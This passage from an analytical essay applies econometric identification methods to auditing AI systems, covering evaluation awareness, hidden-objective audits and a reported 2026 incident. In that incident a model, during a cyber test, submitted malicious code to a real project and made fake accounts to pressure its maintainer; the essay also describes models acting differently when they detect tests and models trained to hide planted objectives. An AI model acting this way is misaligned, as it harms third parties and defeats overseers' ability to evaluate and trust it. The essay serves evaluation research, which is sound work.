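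Lucas's argument encouraged economists to estimate structural models, in the hope that people's preferences would stay the same when policies changed. That approach would work here, because a simulator that included the fine would give an estimate of 2. But an AI system's parameters may be less stable than human preferences, since an operator can edit them. Suppose an operator halves a program's learning rate from 0.2 to 0.1 during an audit, to keep its prices steady. The analyst may correctly estimate 0.1, but the estimate will be wrong once the audit ends and the operator restores the old rate.

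Developers also retrain systems in response to measurements. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of problem "performative prediction" in 2020. They studied models that change the data they are meant to predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto other roads. Repeatedly retraining such a model leads to a stable result if the data respond weakly enough to each new version, but the process may never settle if they respond strongly.

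Suppose a developer wants a system to act half the time but overcorrects after each measurement. The first release acts 90 per cent of the time. If each later release misses the target by half as much as the last, in the opposite direction, the next three act 30, 60 and 45 per cent of the time, and the rate approaches 50 per cent. If the misses stay the same size, the rate alternates between 90 and 10 per cent forever. Pooling the logs from these alternating releases gives an average of 50 per cent, which implies log-odds of 0, although every release has log-odds of either 2.2 or −2.2.

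Lomys and Magnolfi could allow for prices that never settled because the no-regret condition still restricted those prices. An analyst of a retraining cycle has no such condition without knowing how the developer responds. Even when the releases settle at 50 per cent, that rate is the developer's target. It would have been the same if the first release had acted 20 per cent of the time, so the analyst can't use it to infer what the original training produced.

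The fourth assumption can fail without any retraining cycle. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority uses them for control. Suppose a regulator announces that it will judge sellers by their average daily price. One seller's program charges $14 on the two busy days of the week, when 100 customers come each day, and $8.40 on the five quiet days, when 10 come each day. The average daily price is $10, but customers pay $12.88 on average. An analyst who simulates a seller with a steady price can match the $10 but will badly underestimate the real seller's markup.

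The developer of a language model can do something similar by training it on the kinds of question that evaluators ask. A good score then shows that the training worked on those questions, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's other behaviour. The agent itself can also choose its actions to obscure its utility from an observer, as Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

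### Gaps in the log

Operators rarely keep complete records. In indirect inference, the analyst can sometimes correct for the gaps by deleting the same records from the simulated data, and economists have sometimes treated missing records as a minor problem for that reason. Chaudhuri, Frazier and Renault (2016) show in *Indirect Inference with Endogenously Missing Exogenous Variables* that this correction works if the simulator generates the missing items and the analyst can also simulate how they go missing. It fails when the missing items are outside conditions that the simulator takes from the log and their absence depends on what the agent did.

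Suppose a program sets its price at the rival's price plus a markup of 2 and a random shock that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its price is either 3 or 1 above the rival's. The operator always saves the rival's price when the gap is 3, perhaps because high prices trigger a review, but saves it on only one in four of the other days. The analyst can simulate only the days with a saved rival price. On those days the real shock was positive four times out of five, so the average gap is 2.6. The simulator draws new shocks that average zero, so the analyst has to set the markup to 2.6, instead of the true 2, to match that gap.

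Deleting more simulated data can't correct this bias, because the analyst already uses the same days as the real log. Only the real shocks influenced which days the operator recorded in full. Chaudhuri and colleagues found severe bias in their simulations with a multinomial probit. Their correction gives more weight to the kinds of record that are usually incomplete, so the analyst must estimate how likely each record was to be complete.

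The operator may have started deleting records because of the audit, or may have been deleting them under the same storage policy for years. The bias is the same either way, but an operator who reacts to the audit can change the policy again once the analyst has worked out how to correct for the bias.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

The last assumption in the table is that different parameters give different statistics. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses how it can fail when evaluators test a language model. Here θ is a complete hypothesis about the model, covering how it would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem has three conditions:

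1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which the model's behaviour depends on a signal correlated with the test, such as the style of the prompts.
3. Two of the hypotheses imply the same behaviour in every tested history but different behaviour in some of the others.

The test therefore can't distinguish those two hypotheses, however often the evaluator repeats it. This ambiguity differs from that of potential shaping, where several explanations fit the same behaviour, because the two hypotheses here predict different behaviour.

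The proof is that two hypotheses which imply the same behaviour in every tested history give every possible set of test results the same probability. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the third condition, which assumes that the test can't separate some pair of hypotheses. Santos-Grueiro argues that such pairs will exist for any system as complex as a language model, since a finite test places no limit on untested behaviour unless the evaluator assumes something about how it is connected to tested behaviour.

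The proof doesn't use the second condition, so the conclusion would hold even for a system that never notices tests. Santos-Grueiro's illustration, in which an agent has to cross a grid containing lava, includes such a system. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in deployment they are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another uses the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. A third optimises for the shortest route and cuts across the lava when it sees few guardrails. All three pass the test, but only the third has a different objective. The second fails in deployment because it is fragile.

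Test recognition can also undermine estimates of how often a system fails. If behaviour depends only on the input, an evaluator can test the system on inputs drawn at random from real use. A thousand such tests without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails on less than about 0.3 per cent of real inputs. This wouldn't identify the system's objective, but it might be enough for a regulator. The calculation no longer holds if the system can tell that a copied input is a test, because it may respond differently to the same input from a real user.

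The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the troublesome hypotheses are. The hypothesis that a pricing program will double its prices on 1 January 2080 fits today's log as well as the hypothesis that it won't, but nobody would take it seriously without a reason. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as a conditional limit on what evaluators can infer, and accepts that tests can still find failures and rule out any hypothesis that predicts different results. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently when it receives signs of a test. This shows that such models are possible, but not how common they are among released models. A follow-up paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), relates the size of the possible difference in behaviour to how much the model's internal activity reveals about the regime.

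### Can language models tell that they are being tested?

Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real conversations and coding work. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and calculated how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest.

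Some of this ability may come from superficial cues. In a separate comparison, every model rated transcripts of real work as more like real use when one of Anthropic's Claude models had written them than when other models had. The writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for it. They also measured only what models can do when asked. A model working on a task may never check whether it is being tested.

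A model may recognise a test without showing it in its output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In every model, a simple classifier applied to this activity could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to questions from an honesty test contained no sign that it recognised a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which responses would mention one. So in the earlier example, an analyst can't use a log of outputs to count the tests that the model detected.

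*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* suggests that such classifiers may be detecting the characteristic layout of benchmark questions rather than evaluation awareness. The classifiers it examined responded overwhelmingly to that layout and didn't generalise to free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues compared benchmark questions with ordinary chats, so their results may partly reflect layout too.

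It makes little difference to the binding function whether a model represents the idea of a test or only its format. If the model's choices depend on the format, b(θ, 1) and b(θ, 0) will differ. The distinction matters more to an auditor designing a test, because a model that reacts only to the format would behave normally if the auditor wrote like an ordinary user.

The regime also seems to change what models do. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering a model's internal activity along a direction associated with test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may try harder to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. An analyst who knows that a model reacts to tests therefore can't assume that it behaves worse in ordinary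 use.

Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test allowed internet access. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

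Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. An analyst who saw only those nine transcripts would find such actions in every run, although the rate across all 43 was 21 per cent.

The model's reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. If this belief caused the attack, then the attack was a reaction to measurement, and we would expect the model to stop once it had good evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They restarted the task just before the attack, using a summary of the model's earlier work and a simulated internet. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that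 the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

After about four of the additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

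These results are evidence against the simple explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. They aren't conclusive, because the replays were also simulations and the model may have noticed. They also show that asking a model a question and giving it a task can be two different measurement regimes, since parameters fitted to the model's answers would have predicted that it would stop.

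Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants write these files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on.

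This can bias a comparison between tests that the model recognised and tests that it didn't. If a model is more likely to call its target simulated when it is already planning an attack, attacks will be more common in the "recognised" group even if recognition has no effect on behaviour. The pricing log had a similar bias, because the program's own prices influenced which records survived.

AISI also placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table also lists the main reason the models gave in their reasoning for not doing so. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

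| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

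The last two models have the same score, but apparently for different reasons. If an attack became easier, GPT-5.5 might begin to attempt it while Opus 5.5 still refused. An analyst with only the attack rates couldn't distinguish the two models. The stated reasons help, but they come from the models' own reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

Anthropic's models did much better in AISI's alignment tests after Mythos 5, but they also became much better at recognising that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer models raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

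Suppose Opus 5 never attacks when it recognises such a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. It would then have to recognise about 98 per cent of the tests for the attack rate to fall from 60 to 1 per cent. If it recognised only half the tests and never attacked in those, its attack rate in the others would be 2 per cent, and most of the improvement would be real. We can't tell which case applies from how often the model mentions a test, because it may recognise some tests without saying so.

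GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning included the claim that the results of its commands were fabricated. A model may attack more readily than it would on a real network if it concludes that nothing is real, but less readily if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Astra's rate of 32 per cent could therefore overestimate or underestimate its rate in deployment.

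## Can tests, experiments or inside access restore identification?

An auditor who can't tell whether a test raised or lowered a system's attack rate needs more evidence, and the evidence available depends on the auditor's access. Anyone with a log can test a fitted model against it. Experiments require some control over what the system sees or earns, and usually only the developer can let someone look inside the system.

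### The overidentification test

If the analyst matches more statistics than the model has parameters, a wrong model will often fail to fit all of them at once. Dovonon and Hall (2015), in *GMM and Indirect Inference*, describe the standard test of whether the remaining mismatch is too large to be chance. For indirect inference, it uses

J = [S/(1 + S)] × [b̂ − b̄(θ̂)]′ V⁻¹ [b̂ − b̄(θ̂)],

where V is the variance matrix of the observed statistics, S is the number of simulated data sets, and θ̂ is the estimate that makes J smallest. If the structural model is right, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. The degrees of freedom are the number of statistics minus the number of parameters.

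The example model implies values of θ and 2θ for two statistics whose observed values are 1 and 4. With equal weights, the estimate of θ is 1.8, leaving gaps of 0.8 and 0.4. If the statistics are independent, each has a standard error of 0.3, and simulation noise is negligible, J is (0.8² + 0.4²)/0.3² = 8.9. With one degree of freedom, a correct model would give a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so the analyst rejects this one. If the standard errors were 0.5, J would be 3.2 and the analyst would not reject the model, even though it is wrong.

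The chi-squared approximation can be inaccurate in small samples. *Limited-Information Estimation of Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2026) finds in simulations that setting the threshold by bootstrap, which repeats the test on artificial samples, keeps the rate of false rejections close to the intended one even in modest samples. In experiments with widely used macroeconomic models, *Testing macro models by indirect inference* finds that a test based on indirect inference detects false models much more reliably than a likelihood ratio test.

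But the test can only check what the estimation hasn't used. Dovonon and Hall show that estimating p parameters uses up p combinations of the statistics, and J measures the mismatch in the rest. With two statistics and two parameters, nothing is left to check, which is why the learner without a fixed preference for one supplier could fit two statistics perfectly with the wrong learning rate. Adding a third statistic, the effect of the previous day's payoff gap, would reveal the error. Matching the two payoff effects requires α = 0.2 and β = 2.5, but those values imply average log-odds of 0.5, and the real average is 1.

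Extra statistics can't separate the two moving averages, or the original and shaped rewards of the two-state agent, so both answers in each pair pass any test based on them. An overidentification test may also miss an assumption that the data do contradict. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Parametric Separable Models* (2024) simulates data that violate a standard assumption and finds that in most cases the overidentification test rejects that assumption less often than a test designed for it.

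When a test rejects a model, the result doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) notes that a rejection may result from an invalid assumption, the wrong functional form or poor estimates of secondary quantities. If an auditor's simulated learner fails the test, the auditor might have left out a habit, a preference or the system's reaction to the audit.

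### Looking for a second answer

Parameter recovery on simulated data can reveal ambiguity before the analyst uses the real log, but only at the parameter values tested. Testing the whole range can be slow.

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *AI for Structural Estimation*, use neural networks to make a wider search practical. They train the networks on simulated data to approximate the binding function, so that the networks can predict the statistics at any parameter value almost instantly. Duarte and Fonseca use them to check whether the estimation objective has a single minimum for each parameter. In their example, a model of how firms borrow and invest, the method found a better fit in less than 20 minutes than the traditional approach had reached after four days.

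For the moving average, a plot of the objective would show that two parameter values fit equally well. The squared distance is zero at θ = 0.5, rises to 0.01 at θ = 1, and returns to zero at θ = 2. With several parameters, the analyst must re-estimate the others at each value of the one being checked. If the reward scale were instead held fixed at any value, the objective for choice precision would have a single minimum, which would hide that the data determine only the product of the two.

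This kind of check shows whether the model and statistics could give a unique answer, but not whether the real program resembles the model. If several answers are possible, the analyst can sometimes use outside knowledge to choose between them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers agents whose rewards may change at every step before a deadline. Many sequences of rewards fit the same behaviour, and the paper's algorithm finds one with the fewest changes. That choice is sensible if the agent's rewards rarely change, but the analyst can't confirm this from the log.

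### Changing the environment

An auditor who can change the environment can shrink the set of possible reward functions. In Lazzati and Metelli's formalisation, each piece of evidence is compatible with a set of reward functions, and the true one must belong to every set.

For example, the two-state agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and alternates between A and B under both the original and the shaped rewards. Suppose the auditor starts ending sessions with probability 4/9 after each step. A reward one step later then counts for 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 times as much as an immediate one. The agent still alternates under the original rewards, but under the shaped rewards it stays in B, because leaving earns 8.5 less than staying and the reward of 10 for then leaving A is discounted to 5.

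The experiment rules out every other shaped version too, apart from a constant. Suppose that shaping with Φ fits the behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. To fit at 0.5 as well, the same change in rewards must equal shaping with some other function Φ′:

0.9Φ(next) − Φ(current) = 0.5Φ′(next) − Φ′(current).

When the agent stays where it is, this becomes −0.1Φ = −0.5Φ′, so Φ′ = 0.2Φ in both states. When it goes from A to B, the equation becomes 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.1Φ(B) − 0.2Φ(A), which requires Φ(A) = Φ(B). Shaping then adds the same number to every reward, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues proved more generally in 2021 that if an agent follows the usual choice formula, its behaviour under two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies its reward function up to a constant.

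Penalising the agent for leaving B would not have reduced the ambiguity, because a penalty changes neither where actions lead nor how much the future counts. The result also requires the agent to keep the same rewards and work out a new best policy when the environment changes. A pricing program that reads from a stored table would keep behaving as before, and an analyst who assumed it had adapted would infer the wrong rewards. Changing the environment also cannot rule out the planner that chooses the worst plan under reversed rewards.

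### Randomising payoffs

Changes in payoffs can resolve other ambiguities. Suppose a pricing program charges a high price rather than a low one with log-odds of 2. The high price might earn $2 more for a program with a choice precision of 1, or $0.50 more for a program with a precision of 4. After an auditor imposes a fine of $1.20 on high prices and the program has learned about it, the less precise program still charges the high price 69 per cent of the time, while the more precise one does so 6 per cent of the time. The auditor can therefore infer from the response how sensitive the program is to a dollar of profit, provided that the program counts fines as lost profit.

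Randomised bonuses can also separate a program's memory from the persistence of its market. Without payoff records, a learner with α = 0.1 in a fast-changing market looked the same as one with α = 0.5 in a slow-changing market. Suppose the auditor pays a bonus of 1 for using the first supplier on randomly chosen days. Each bonus raises both programs' log-odds of choosing that supplier by 0.50 the next day. The market doesn't carry the bonus forward, so the effect that remains a day later depends only on the program's memory. It is 0.45 for the slow learner and 0.25 for the fast one. Bonuses can also make a settled program adjust again.

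An auditor can randomise parts of a language model's prompt. In one investigation in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that returned random whole numbers. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers automated such investigations, with 5 to 15 experiments on each unexpected behaviour, at a cost of roughly $1 to $2. These experiments show which part of a prompt causes a behaviour, but they don't show what the model values.

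Randomisation ensures that decisions with and without the change don't differ systematically in any other way. The system can still react to the test, and randomisation removes that reaction from the estimate only if it is the same in both groups. Suppose a system's log-odds of taking an action are 2 in ordinary use and would be 3 with a bonus.

| Reaction to the test | Log-odds without bonus | Log-odds with bonus | Estimated effect |
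|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-odds fall by 2 in every test | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| System detects half the tests and then acts 50% of the time | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| As above, but every bonus reveals the test | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

If detecting a test lowers the system's log-odds of acting by 2 in both groups, the fall cancels when the auditor subtracts one group from the other. It doesn't cancel if the system acts half the time in every detected test. Its log-odds then fall to zero in both groups, by 2 without the bonus and by 3 with it, so the bonus appears to have no effect. If the bonus itself reveals the test, the system appears to avoid the bonus.

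The problem is smaller if the operator randomises payoffs during ordinary use, because small random changes then wouldn't indicate a test. This requires the operator's cooperation, and the operator may also be reacting to the audit.

### Modelling or bounding the reaction

An auditor who can't prevent a reaction can include the measurement regime in the simulation. If the system detects a share q of tests and acts with probability d when it does, its probability of acting in ordinary use is

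p = (observed share − qd)/(1 − q).

With known values of q and d, the auditor can correct the estimate exactly. Otherwise, a limit on each still gives a range. In the earlier example, the system acted in 69 per cent of tests. If d is 50 per cent and the system detects at most half the tests, p lies between 69 and 88 per cent, so the undisturbed log-odds lie between 0.8 and 2. The range depends heavily on what the auditor is willing to assume about d:

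| Share of actions in detected tests | Range of undisturbed log-odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.8 to 3.9 |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | −0.5 upwards, without limit |

In the last case the auditor can't even tell whether the system usually acts in ordinary use. Sampling error widens the ranges further. If the 69 per cent came from 1,000 independent choices, the range of 0.8 to 2.0 would become roughly 0.7 to 2.7.

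For models with more parameters, the auditor could use the method that Li and Henry developed for games with several equilibria. The auditor would let the share of tests that the system detects take any value up to one half, and keep each θ for which some permitted share reproduces the auxiliary statistics. Li and Henry note that their framework also covers logs with records missing for reasons the analyst knows little about. They assume that the true process is among those the model allows, so if the system detects 60 per cent of tests, the auditor may discard the true θ.

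Evidence about detection can come from inside the system. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the text indicated that Claude recognised it was being evaluated on 26 per cent of problems. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never mentioned that it might be in a test, and below 1 per cent in real conversations. If q were 26 per cent in the example, the undisturbed log-odds would be 1.1. If the tool had missed half of the detected tests, q would be 52 per cent and the log-odds would be 2.2, so the auditor would also need to know how reliable the tool is.

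### Token probabilities and training records

Token probabilities can serve as a measure of utility gaps, and they also remove sampling error. Ten thousand choices may be too few to show the direction of a very weak preference, but an auditor who can read the probability of a one-word answer needs only one query. That probability still applies only to that prompt in that regime, so it doesn't resolve reward ambiguity or rule out reactions to the test.

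Training records resolve more because they contain the training reward and show which algorithm the developer used, so nobody has to infer either. For a pricing program, the auditor could run the learning code as the structural model instead of guessing how the program learns, which would remove most of the risk of simulating the wrong kind of agent.

Training records don't show what a system learned to pursue. If guardrails had been present throughout training in Santos-Grueiro's lava grid, the same reward and training data could have produced any of the three agents that passed the test. Santos-Grueiro argues that telling such agents apart requires information beyond inputs and outputs, such as signals from inside the model.

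### Searching for planted objectives

To test whether investigators can use such signals, researchers train an objective or behaviour into a model and ask investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its training reward. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three teams found the objective. The team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data. The successful teams could search that data, so their result doesn't show how much they could have learned from the model's internal activity alone.

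Anthropic later addressed this with an automated auditor. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without the training data, the auditor identified the motivation in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could read the translated activity, compared with less than 3 per cent when it used other interpretability tools.

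Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader comparison with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was also trained not to admit it. Some of these behaviours are closer to habits than objectives. An automated investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, its guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most effective tool used another language model to write varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. This raised the rate to 58 per cent without reading any internal activity.

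Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in concealment. The tools raised average success on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger concealment training, partly because noisy results can distract an investigator from more useful questions.

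A model's own explanations complicate these comparisons, because an investigator may succeed just by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, each following a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining it. An investigator saw ten decisions, sometimes with one additional source of evidence, and predicted the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

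| Evidence | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that researchers can label. Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when its explanations were true, while relevance patching worked best when they were false or missing. The sparse autoencoder added nothing, apparently because its features showed which information was present rather than how the model used it.

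Zhong and colleagues also prove that any internal tool can improve the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool provides about the next decision beyond the earlier decisions and the explanation. If I is 0.005 nats, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points. In these experiments, relevance patching helped most when the investigator had only three decisions to study, and its lead shrank as the number grew, so inside access mostly reduced the number of queries needed. It would be more valuable against a system that recognises tests, because more queries might never reveal how the system behaves when it isn't being tested.

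### Does internal evidence identify an objective?

An analyst can simulate how a pricing program's parameters affect its prices. Nobody has a comparable simulator for the internal activity a given objective would produce in a language model. Internal measurements provide more statistics, but without a simulator the analyst has to assume or learn the binding function that links objectives to those statistics. Planted objectives help because the right answer is known, as in parameter recovery, but the lessons may not carry over to objectives that nobody planted.

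Planted objectives can be easier to find than those in deployed systems. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote a fictional dessert brand or one of two eccentric causes. In all six runs, the internal feature for the planted objective ranked first among the candidates. But the researchers already knew which prompts triggered the objective, and they ranked the features by comparing those prompts with prompts that didn't. An auditor of a deployed system would have to find the right comparison first.

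Karvonen and colleagues took three tools that had succeeded on planted behaviours and tested them on behaviours that nobody had planted. A language model read a transcript and predicted whether a change to the prompt would alter the target model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Planted behaviours are often easy to notice because they leave concepts in a model's internal activity that are unrelated to the prompt, whereas ordinary behaviours usually depend on something already in the prompt. When the target's internal activity was translated into text, the text often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but it stated the connection between them for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the behaviour.

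The translations can also be wrong. One copy of the model describes the internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description can score well without being true. Anthropic reports that the tool sometimes invents details that aren't in the transcript, and recommends looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods.

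Altering a system's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Suppose an auditor finds that a number inside a pricing program rises with expected revenue. The program might be maximising that number, or using it only as a forecast for ordering stock. If the auditor increases the number for one price and the program switches to that price, the number influences its choice of price. The auditor would still need to repeat the experiment in ordinary use, because a program that recognises audits could choose prices differently outside them.
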